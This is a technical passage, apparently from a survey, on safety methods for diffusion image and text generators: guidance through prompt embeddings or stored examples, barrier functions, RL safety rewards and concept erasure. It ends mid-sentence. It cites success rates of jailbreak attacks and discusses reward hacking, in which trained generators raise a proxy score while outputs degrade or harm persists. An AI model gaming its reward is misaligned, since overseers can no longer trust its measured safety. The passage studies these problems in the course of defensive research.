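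A moving average removes errors that vary between steps, but not errors that point the same way at every step, as those from a persistent association in CLIP would. The decay of 0.99 also needs adjusting for other samplers. Vaeth and colleagues trained their own models with 400 steps. In a 50-step sampler, a constant gradient would reach only 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of its full strength by the end.

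### Safe Text embedding Guidance

The guidance so far changes the noisy picture directly. Na and colleagues call this Safe Data Guidance and use it as a baseline. Their own method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), changes the vectors of the prompt instead:

$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g\big(\hat x_0(x_t,c)\big).$$

The constant ρ sets the strength of the steering. The sampler computes x̂₀ with the current prompt vectors, scores it, and backpropagates the gradient through the encoder and the denoising network to the prompt vectors. It then updates the vectors and uses them to take the denoising step.

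Na and colleagues give two reasons for moving the prompt. First, unsafe pictures often come from unsafe prompts, so it makes sense to correct the prompt. Second, data guidance needs g to be proportional to the true probability that a picture is safe, whereas a CLIP similarity at best ranks pictures correctly. Another advantage, which may matter as much, is that every change has to pass through the generator. The prompt vectors don't directly control single pixels, so an invisible pixel pattern should be harder to produce, though not impossible.

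Their theorem describes the effect of the update on the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log q_t\big(x_t\mid c+\rho\nabla_c g_t\big)=\nabla_{x_t}\log q_t(x_t\mid c)+\nabla_{x_t}\big\{\rho\,\nabla_c g_t^{\top}\,\nabla_c\log q_t(x_t\mid c)\big\}+O(\rho^2),$$

where g_t is the expected safety of the finished picture given x_t and c. The proof expands log q_t to first order in c and takes the gradient. The new term has the form of safe guidance, with exp(ρ ∇_c g_t · ∇_c log q_t) in the place of the probability that x_t leads to a safe picture. This quantity is large when the change of prompt that increases safety would also make the current x_t more likely. Na and colleagues conclude that STG balances safety against the model's own distribution.

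The theorem does not guarantee safety. It holds for small ρ and does not bound how often unsafe pictures occur. The gradient on the left also includes how the prompt update varies with x_t, but the sampler treats the updated prompt as fixed when it evaluates the score, so it applies only part of the term that the theorem describes.

The choice of g depends on the ban. For nudity, Na and colleagues set g to minus the sum of the NudeNet detector's confidence scores for each exposed body part. For violence, g is minus the CLIP similarity to the text "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", so one embedding has to cover several modes. For an artist's style, g is the similarity to "art" minus the similarity to the artist's name. So only the violence and style bans use distances in an encoder. To save time, the sampler updates the prompt only in the middle steps and only when the unsafe score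 −g is at least τ.

For violence, Na and colleagues tested STG with 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts, which attackers optimised against safety methods. GPT-4o judged whether each picture was safe. The last column gives the visual similarity to the unguided picture, where 1 means no change.

| Generator | Safe without STG | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.18 | τ = 0.16 | Similarity, τ = 0.20 to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
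| FLUX | 11% | 28% | 53% | 70% | 0.85 to 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 42% | 54% | 68% | 0.76 to 0.57 |
| SDXL | 4% | 25% | 50% | 77% | 0.88 to 0.80 |
| LCM (four steps) | 2% | 23% | 52% | 80% | 0.66 to 0.48 |

Lowering τ by 0.04, to 0.16, raises the share of safe pictures from around a quarter to around three quarters on most of these models. An unrelated picture and caption typically have a cosine close to 0.16, so the method probably corrects many harmless pictures too. The harm to them seems small, as SDXL's CLIP score on ordinary captions, which measures the match between picture and text, fell from 33.80 to 33.02.

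On nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced safe pictures 8% of the time. Safe Latent Diffusion reached 76% with a similarity to the original of 0.65, and SAFREE reached 36% with 0.73. STG reached 79% with 0.90 and, at a stronger setting, 88% with 0.84. NudeNet was used both to guide STG and to evaluate the pictures, which favours STG. When Na and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different classifier, STG still did better than the other methods at a comparable similarity.

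The comparison with data guidance is the most relevant to the choice to move the prompt. After protection against nudity, STG had an FID of 22.0 on ordinary captions, compared with 23.2 for the unprotected model and 26.9 for data guidance (lower is better). In the test on styles, GPT-4o recognised the painter Kelly McKernan in 90% of the unprotected pictures, 30% with data guidance and 10% with STG. It recognised Van Gogh in 30% with either method.

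STG needs much more memory because the gradient passes back through the denoising network. Memory use for a batch of four pictures rose from 8.2 to 45.4 gigabytes, and the time rose from 15.8 seconds to between 24 and 51 seconds, depending on how often STG updated the prompt. Half-precision arithmetic cut memory use to 22.8 gigabytes with little effect on safety.

### Moving the latent with two CLIP similarities

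*EGLOCE* (Ahn, Yoon and Baik, 2026) also measures similarity in CLIP, but adjusts the generator's noisy latent code z_t. At each step, the sampler decodes the current estimate into a picture and computes two energies. The *repulsion energy* is the picture's cosine similarity to the forbidden text, and the *retention energy* is minus its cosine similarity to the user's prompt. The sampler updates z_t by gradient descent several times per step to lower both.

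Write f for the embedding of the estimate, r for that of the forbidden text and p for that of the prompt, all of length one. The weighted sum of the two energies is

$$\lambda_{\text{rep}}\,f\cdot r-\lambda_{\text{ret}}\,f\cdot p=f\cdot(\lambda_{\text{rep}}\,r-\lambda_{\text{ret}}\,p).$$

Staying close to the prompt and moving away from the forbidden text combine into a single direction in the encoder's embedding space. The repulsion has no distance threshold, so it continues even when the estimate is far from the forbidden text. If the prompt itself asks for nudity, its embedding points in a similar direction to that of the forbidden text, so the retention term partly cancels the repulsion.

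Ahn and colleagues added their method to existing safeguards. With RECE, which edits the generator's weights, the rate of unsafe pictures on the I2P prompts fell from 14.1% to 9.2%. With Safe Latent Diffusion, it fell only from 39.6% to 37.4%. With ESD, which fine-tunes the generator, it fell from 29.1% to 22.8% on Ring-A-Bell but rose from 40.6% to 41.7% on another set of attack prompts. Pictures matched ordinary captions better when the method was added to either ESD or Safe Latent Diffusion, so the retention term seems to work more reliably than the repulsion.

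### Repelling from stored examples

A designer can also list unsafe pictures instead of describing them. The *Safe Denoiser*, which Kim and colleagues published in 2025, does this with an exact identity. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, restate it. Split the training data into safe and unsafe pictures, and let π be the probability that the noisy picture x_t came from an unsafe one. The model's estimate is then a mixture:

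$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[x_0\mid x_t]+\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[x_0\mid x_t].$$

Solving for the safe part gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[x_0\mid x_t]=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]+\beta^*\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[x_0\mid x_t]\big),\qquad \beta^*=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The weight β* is the odds that x_t came from an unsafe picture. At π = 0.2 it is 0.25, and at π = 0.9 it is 9, so the correction grows as the sample approaches unsafe material. With the exact β* and exact estimates, the sampler would draw only from the safe pictures.

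The sampler estimates the unsafe average from N stored examples and weights each by how likely it is to have produced x_t. With Gaussian noise, the weight of example y is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\alpha_t y\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

This distance is measured in the generator's own space, which for Stable Diffusion is the compressed code, and does not involve a semantic encoder. Early in sampling, the noise is large, so the weights are nearly equal and the unsafe average is close to the centroid of the examples. Later, the nearest example has most of the weight.

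The weight β* cannot be computed at every step, because its denominator requires comparing x_t with all the safe training data. Kim and colleagues replace the weight with the average likelihood of x_t under the stored examples, multiplied by a constant η that the developer tunes.

*Sparse repellency* uses a sharper rule. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Shielded Diffusion*, draw a ball of radius r around each protected picture z_k. When the estimate x̂₀ falls inside a ball, they move it straight out to the surface:

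$$\Delta=\sum_k\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r}{\|\hat x_0-z_k\|}-1\right)(\hat x_0-z_k).$$

If r = 1 and the estimate is 0.25 from the centre, the factor is 3 and the estimate moves outwards by 0.75. The correction is zero outside all the balls. Kirchhof and colleagues also derived a softer correction from Bayes' rule, but its weight never reached zero and they struggled to set its strength.

The corrected estimate is certain to lie outside all the balls if they are disjoint, but not if they overlap. For example, if two balls of radius 0.8 are centred at 0 and 1 on a line, the first pushes an estimate at 0.4 by +0.4 and the second pushes it by −0.2, so it ends at 0.6, still inside both. Examples of one harmful concept are likely to need overlapping balls, because gaps between the balls would leave some harmful pictures uncovered.

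Kirchhof and colleagues designed their method to make pictures more varied and to avoid copying training pictures, and they use it to shield all 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet. They measure distance in pixels or in the generator's latent space. Such a distance suits a ban on copies but fits a ban on a concept poorly, since two gory pictures can have hardly any pixels in common, and a gory picture may be closer to a harmless one with the same background than to another gory one.

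*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, ICLR 2026) extends the Safe Denoiser to flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of the noise. It presumably also compares samples with examples in the generator's own space. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tests Safety-Guided Flow added to two older safeguards. The first three columns of the table give the success rates of nudity attacks, and the last two describe pictures generated from ordinary captions.

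| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |
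| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

Safety-Guided Flow clearly helps both safeguards, even in a comparison reported in the paper on a rival method, Decoupled Safety Control. The rival method is based on the criticism that most guidance methods use the same unsafe reference to define what is banned, detect a violation, choose the correction and decide when to stop. One direction cannot serve all these purposes when harmful and harmless content overlap. Decoupled Safety Control therefore compares the direction that suppresses the harm with the direction that preserves the prompt. It rejects a correction if the two overlap too much, and uses the original safeguard if no other correction is suitable.

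These methods also differ on when to intervene. Yusuf and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that repulsion from examples should be strong early and then fade, or it damages the picture. Ahn and colleagues found that erasure with CLIP needs the middle and late steps, because even small remnants of a concept are visible. This difference makes sense if early steps settle the layout and an encoder can recognise a concept only once the estimated image has enough detail.

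### Text diffusion models

Some language models also generate by diffusion. A masked text diffusion model starts from a sequence of blank tokens, predicts all positions at once, and fills them in over several steps. The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), from Yusuf, Jiang and Park, applies the Safe Denoiser to such models, using 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts as the stored examples.

The Gaussian distance makes no sense for words, so SAD counts tokens. If each token survives the noise with probability α_t, the chance that a reference text produces the current partly blank text is

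$$\alpha_t^{\text{matches}}\,(1-\alpha_t)^{\text{blanks}},$$

and it is zero if any visible token disagrees with the reference. After a few steps, nearly every reference would have weight zero. SAD therefore gives mismatches a small positive weight and divides the logarithm by the length of the reference. The comparison is position by position, so a synonym counts as a mismatch, and so does the same sentence shifted by one token.

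SAD lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 38.4% to 32.6% on MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% on a larger model, LLaDA. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, it reduced the success rate of the PAD attack from 45.6% to 29.6%, but that of the DIJA attack only from 59.5% to 57.4%. On jailbreak prompts without a special attack, refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the success rate barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. Evidently, the model was often neither refusing nor producing output that the judge counted as harmful. Yusuf, Jiang and Park warn that their automatic judges may be sensitive to the style of the output.

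The SAD paper describes the method as steering towards "provably safe regions", but says in its discussion that it is "not a safety certificate". The exact identity needs the true β*, but SAD uses a tuned constant, a finite list of examples and a modified likelihood. Yusuf and colleagues state more directly in *The Tokens Strike Back* that the implementation has no theoretical safety guarantee because of how SAD approximates β*.

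Their extension, SADDER, applies SAD's correction only at positions where the model's internal representation is closer to a harmful average than to a safe one. This is the midpoint rule from the discussion of centroids. They prove that the result is exact if the correction's strength at each position equals the odds that the position is unsafe. An on/off correction cannot meet this condition in general, because zero strength is right only where the probability of harm is zero. Yusuf and colleagues accept that SADDER is also approximate.

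The table shows results for LLaDA with prompts from two collections, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and BeaverTails. Perplexity, reported here for harmless prompts, measures how improbable the text is under another language model. A high value suggests garbled output. "Best of eight" generates eight texts and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Method | Unsafe, RTP | Perplexity, RTP | Unsafe, BeaverTails | Perplexity, BeaverTails | Model evaluations |
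|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.6% | 17.5 | 38.6% | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 30.0 | 27.1% | 47.1 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 29.9% | 27.8 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 19.5 | 18.6% | 19.5 | 256 |

SADDER damages harmless text much less than SAD does, but it is not always safer. On another model, Duo, SAD had the lower unsafe rate at every strength. On LLaDA, best of eight was considerably safer than either method but required eight times the computation. A developer with enough computing power may therefore do better with selection than with guidance, although selection brought no improvement on another model, UDLM.

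### Barrier functions

Control engineers have a stricter tool for keeping a system inside a permitted set. A *barrier function* H is positive inside the set and negative outside it. For an encoder-defined ban, let s be the progress of sampling, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, and let

$$H(s)=\tau-\cos\big(\varphi(\hat x_0(s)),\,r\big).$$

The method requires that H never fall too fast:

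$$\frac{dH}{ds}\ge-\kappa H,\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad H(s)\ge H(0)\,e^{-\kappa s}.$$

The implication holds because the derivative of e^{κs}H is then never negative. A sample that starts in the permitted set therefore stays there, and one that starts outside has to approach it. With τ = 0.19, an initial score of 0.29 and κ = 5, H starts at −0.10 and ends no lower than −0.0007, so the final score is at most 0.1907. The designer can bring the final score below 0.19 by setting τ slightly lower.

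The sampler enforces the condition with the smallest sufficient correction. Let D be the rate at which H would change without help, and G the gradient of H with respect to the sample. The correction to the sample's velocity is

$$u=\max(0,\,-\kappa H-D)\,\frac{G}{\|G\|^2}.$$

The correction is zero whenever the generator already satisfies the condition. If G is zero, as it was for the double exposure, no correction of this kind exists. The proof assumes continuous time, while a real sampler takes a few dozen steps, so a careful developer would still check the finished picture.

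When everything works, the method proves that the finished picture satisfies cos(φ(x₀), r) ≤ τ. A filter that computes the same cosine can prove this too, but it only withholds pictures that fail, while a barrier method is meant to produce one that passes. In robotics, the constraint can be on the quantity people care about, such as the distance between an arm and a wall. Here the constraint is on CLIP's score, and the correction u follows the gradient of that score. If the sample leaves the forbidden region through pixel changes too small to see, the proof still holds even though the picture shows the same content as before.

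## Using the encoder as a training reward

Guidance corrects one picture at a time. To change the generator itself, a developer can use the encoder's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. After training, the generator runs at its usual speed without the encoder.

The drawback is that training optimises much harder against a single fixed encoder than guidance does. Kumar and colleagues trained SafeDiffusion-R1 with about 300,000 gradient updates, all based on the same frozen encoder. An encoder flaw that would spoil one picture under guidance can affect every later picture after training, because its effect is stored in the weights. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between a changing generator and a static scorer among the reasons why image generators overfit to quirks of the score.

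### How a score changes the weights

Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as a decision. The sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the generator has a definite probability of moving from one noisy picture z_t to the next:

$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)=-\frac{\|z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\eta_t^2}+\text{const.}$$

Here μ_θ is the next picture that the generator predicts and η_t is the amount of fresh noise. The algorithm raises the probability of steps that led to a good picture and lowers the probability of steps that led to a bad one. It does not need the encoder's gradient, so the reward can also come from a detector or a vision-language model.

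SafeDiffusion-R1 uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm originally developed for language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of K pictures (16 in the main experiments) with rewards r₁, …, r_K. Each picture's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)+\delta},$$

where sd is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ρ for the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the picture, training maximises the average of

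$$\min\big(\rho A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\big).$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change a step's probability by more than a factor of 1 ± ε in one round. Comparing pictures within a group removes the need for a second network that predicts the expected reward (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*).

The normalisation suits rewards that vary in scale between prompts, but it also enlarges trivial differences. Rewards of 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.2550, 0.2551, 0.2552 and 0.2553 give nearly the same advantages, although these smaller differences may be pure noise.

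### The steered reward of SafeDiffusion-R1

Rewarding similarity between picture and prompt would train the generator to draw nudity whenever a prompt asks for it. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by changing the text the picture has to match. Their embeddings come from HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between pictures.

They average the embeddings of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", into a centroid s, and those of three phrases about nudity and pornography into a centroid h. The *safety direction* is the normalised difference:

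$$v=\frac{s-h}{\|s-h\|}.$$

A prompt with embedding p counts as unsafe when p·v < 0, which means that it is more similar on average to the unsafe phrases than to the safe ones. For such a prompt, the reward uses a shifted target:

$$p'=\frac{p+\alpha v}{\|p+\alpha v\|},\qquad r=\begin{cases}f\cdot p'&\text{if }p\cdot v<0\\ f\cdot p&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where f is the picture's embedding and α = 0.5. The generator still receives the original prompt. (The pseudocode leaves out the check and shifts every prompt.)

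Because GRPO compares only pictures made from the same prompt, the length of p + αv has practically no effect on the advantages. For an unsafe prompt, the effective reward is therefore

$$f\cdot p+\frac{\alpha}{\|s-h\|}\,\big(f\cdot s-f\cdot h\big).$$

The first term still favours a picture that shows what the prompt asked for, including the nudity, so α has to be large enough for the second term to outweigh it. Suppose a nude picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the prompt and a position of −0.10 along v, while a clothed one has a similarity of 0.26 and a position of 0.05. At α = 0.5, the clothed picture scores higher, with 0.285 against 0.25. At α = 0.2, the nude one scores higher, with 0.28 against 0.27.

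### Results and the choice of anchor phrases

Kumar and colleagues trained small add-on weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones. They report that inappropriate content fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, but these results come from different models. The first model uses both the safe and unsafe phrases, while the second uses only the unsafe ones, apparently with a full stop in place of the safe phrases.

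| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe and unsafe phrases | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate pictures, overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |
| Nudity detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Chest, genitals or buttocks only | 304 | 4 | 3 |
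| FID, ordinary captions | 37.35 | 52.28 | 48.50 |

Most of the remaining detections were of feet, bellies and armpits, so the two models hardly differ on explicit nudity. The model with both sets of phrases is clearly better overall.

Q16 scored the inappropriate pictures and NudeNet counted the body parts. Results from these tools vary a good deal between laboratories. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) reports 810 body parts for the same generator, I2P prompts and NudeNet detection threshold, compared with 646 here. A difference of a dozen detections between methods in separate papers therefore means little.

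On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Much of this gain occurred because the harmless training prompts closely resembled GenEval's. Accuracy was 44.12% when training used only nudity prompts.

The choice of phrases can also severely degrade a model. With a more varied set written by ChatGPT, GenEval accuracy fell to 10.8%. Another run, with over 30,000 safety prompts, also used an extended list of phrases, according to the appendix, but reached 48.8%, so the length of the list alone does not explain the drop.

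### What one direction can explain

Although the unsafe training prompts were about nudity, the model also produced less violence, self-harm and hate. Kumar and colleagues present this as strong generalisation to other kinds of harm, but the reward was broader than the prompts. Its direction v was never only about nudity, because the safe phrases include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and one that rules out gore and weapons.

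The model trained with only unsafe phrases supports this reading. Those phrases were all sexual, and the model improved much less on violence and self-harm. It produced slightly more harassment and illegal-activity content than the original generator. Much of the generalisation therefore seems to come from the safe phrases.

A direction between two centroids gives each picture a single number, its position along the line from "pornographic" to "wholesome". Training that raises this number for nudity prompts changes weights that other prompts also use, and could make all pictures look more like wholesome photographs. Such a general shift would lower the rates in many categories even if the model had not learned what self-harm or hate looks like. It would also fit the rise in FID on ordinary captions from 37.35 to 52.28, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated pictures.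 Harmless prompts about boxing or surgery would help test this explanation, because a general shift would weaken those pictures too.

CLIP largely ignores negation, so the safe phrase with "no gore, no weapons" may pull the safe centroid towards gore and weapons. Violent content still fell, which suggests that this effect was small here or that the other phrases outweighed it.

### When the score rises and the pictures get worse

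*Reward hacking* happens when training raises the measured reward, or proxy, while performance on the true goal falls. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives two early examples. A generator rewarded for pictures that are hard to compress eventually produced noise. Another, rewarded by a vision-language model for drawing a given number of animals, wrote the number into the picture instead.

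An encoder's similarity score has the same weakness. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used plain CLIP similarity to the prompt as the reward, and after many steps the pictures deteriorated while the score improved. The score can also be misleading in image editing, where optimisation changes a picture instead of the generator's weights. In *FASTER* (2026), optimising the CLIP score for a request to add sunglasses raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Another method added sunglasses but scored only 0.271.

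Human-preference reward models can also miss visible defects. This includes HPS, which supplies the embeddings for SafeDiffusion-R1. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one with defects such as distorted objects. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53% of the pairs, barely better than guessing.

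When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, its pictures became over-saturated and matched the requested objects less well. Other measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. But realism on WISE, a separate benchmark, rose from 0.355 to 0.452 after training on HPS, and to 0.576 when a second reward penalised defects. Reward hacking can occur alongside real improvement, and a single quality score may miss the hacking.

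### GARDO

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) measured reward hacking in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two rewards, GenEval and the accuracy of written text in the picture. It also tracked scores that the reward did not include, such as HPSv3 (a newer preference model) and the diversity of pictures made from the same prompt.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original generator π_ref. Training then maximises the proxy reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of pictures differs from the old one. The best possible solution has the form

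$$p^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde R(x)/\beta\big),$$

where R̃ is the proxy. Take two pictures that were equally likely before training, one of which scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.04 it becomes about 12 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 about 22,000 times. A weak penalty therefore lets small scoring errors dominate, whereas a strong one also blocks genuine improvement.

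GARDO applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures. A picture's suspicion score is the share of the batch it outscores on the proxy, minus the average share it outscores on two other reward models. A picture that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but 30% and 40% on the others gets a score of 0.60. Penalising about the top 10% by this score was enough. GARDO also periodically resets π_ref to the current generator. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, another frozen encoder.

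| Training | Score used as reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text accuracy, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text accuracy, penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

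GARDO keeps nearly all of the gain in the rewarded score and avoids most of the damage. The ordinary penalty still gives better HPSv3 scores, and after training on GenEval, GARDO's HPSv3 score is below the original generator's. The runs with the ordinary penalty also skipped the division by the standard deviation, and skipping it reduced reward hacking somewhat by itself. The GARDO paper lists two other quality scores as unseen, but these are weaker evidence because they come from the models that GARDO uses to find suspicious pictures.

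SafeDiffusion-R1 also has a KL penalty, but computes it from the ratio ρ, which compares the current weights with those that produced the latest pictures. The penalty therefore limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the original generator.

### Tests of safety rewards

These experiments with GARDO and HPS concern text, composition and visual appeal. There is less evidence on safety rewards, but Kumar and colleagues include one direct test. They rewarded the generator with the negative of the CLIP similarity between its images and unsafe prompts. Any image that doesn't match those prompts earns a high reward, even a meaningless one.

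| Reward | Unsafe score (NudeNet) | Match with text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Minus CLIP similarity | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steered reward | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The generator collapsed to structureless pictures that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe, yet it met the safety objective and its pictures passed an independent detector. The run also contained no harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the steered reward.

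Han and Li found a milder form of this problem when they used a trained nudity classifier as the only reward. Between epochs 10 and 50, the share of pictures without detected nudity rose from 90.8% to 96.1%, while the CLIP score fell from 31.05 to 29.84. They also tried a reward based only on CLIP similarity, including similarity to the text "a photo of person wearing cloth". With this reward, 93.9% of pictures had no detected nudity and the CLIP score stayed at 31.01. It seems safer to include a description of the wanted picture in the reward than to only penalise unwanted content.

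Other designers add similar terms to their rewards. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) combines a nudity detector with a reward for matching the prompt with the forbidden concept removed. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) keeps the generator frozen and trains a small network to choose how strongly to suppress unsafe content during sampling. The final reward includes an aesthetic score and CLIP similarity to the prompt, because Han and Lee expect quality to suffer if training only reduces nudity.

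A more dangerous kind of reward hacking than the missing sunglasses would improve the safety score while leaving the harm in the picture. For nudity, the SafeDiffusion-R1 results are evidence against this, since NudeNet's detections fell sharply and NudeNet does not use CLIP. SafeDiffusion-R1 measures hate, self-harm and the other categories with Q16, which runs on CLIP and may miss the same harmful pictures as the reward.

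## Erasing a concept from prompt embeddings and model weights

Concept erasure aims to remove one named concept from a generator and keep the rest, which is a narrower aim than using a reward to raise one score across everything the generator does. Developers usually take the text embedding of a word such as "nudity" as the reference point and use it to edit either each incoming prompt or the generator's weights.

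Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that when a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can switch off a step that edits prompts. Edits to the weights can't be switched off this way. But a prompt-editing step lets the developer change the list of forbidden terms at any time, and it can't permanently damage the generator.

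### Projecting prompts away from forbidden terms

SAFREE is the best-known method of the prompt-editing kind. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, place the embeddings of several forbidden terms, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography", side by side as the columns of a matrix C. The weighted sums of these columns form a subspace that stands for the harmful concept. The matrix

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

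projects any vector onto this subspace, and I − P_C keeps the remainder. For a single term c of length one, the remainder of p is p − (c·p)c. With several terms, the inverse corrects for the overlap between them.

SAFREE has to find out which words in the prompt carry the concept. It leaves out one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far this average is from the harmful subspace. If the rest of the prompt moves away from the subspace once "nude" is gone, then "nude" was probably what held it close. SAFREE flags a token when its distance is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens. It then replaces the flagged token's embedding p with

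$$p_{\text{safe}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p,$$

where P_I projects onto the space spanned by the averages that leave out one token. This keeps the new vector close to the rest of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues argue that deleting the token, or putting a random one in its place, breaks up the sentence and spoils the picture.

Applying I − P_C removes the vector's component in the harmful subspace, but applying P_I afterwards can put some of it back, because the prompt's own space generally overlaps the harmful subspace.

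The projection also removes part of the component that all CLIP text embeddings share. Unrelated captions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, so projecting out one forbidden term removes about a quarter of the squared length of an unrelated text's embedding. SAFREE limits this damage by changing only the flagged tokens.

The method also adjusts how many denoising steps use the edited prompt. It sets this number to 10·sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)), where p_proj is the prompt with every token projected, so it is always between 5 and 9. SAFREE also weakens image features linked to the flagged tokens. Yoon and colleagues report 22% less unsafe output than with other training-free methods, across five sets of prompts.

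### Redirecting a concept inside the generator

In Stable Diffusion, text reaches the denoising network through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a text embedding c by a matrix W_k to get a key, which determines where in the picture the word applies, and by a matrix W_v to get a value, which determines what the word contributes. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only these two matrices. Their method, UCE, takes a set E of concepts to erase, each with a harmless *anchor* c*, and a set P of concepts to preserve. For each matrix W it minimises

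$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

The first sum makes the layer respond to "Kelly McKernan" as it used to respond to "art". For nudity, the anchor is the empty prompt. The second sum holds the response to the preserved concepts in place. Because the objective is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

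$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_{\text{old}}c_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The edit takes less than a minute and needs no training. Without a third term in the objective, the inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that adding this term, often a small penalty λ‖W − W_old‖², guarantees that the inverse exists.

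According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. It can also make many edits at once, but the model's outputs get much worse when there are too many. After Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, the FID on ordinary captions was 15.1, against 14.5 for the original model, and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.3 to 30.1. After they erased 500, the FID was 72.4 and the CLIP score was 21.1.

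ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes the denoising network instead. It keeps a frozen copy of the original, with weights θ*, and trains the new weights θ to minimise

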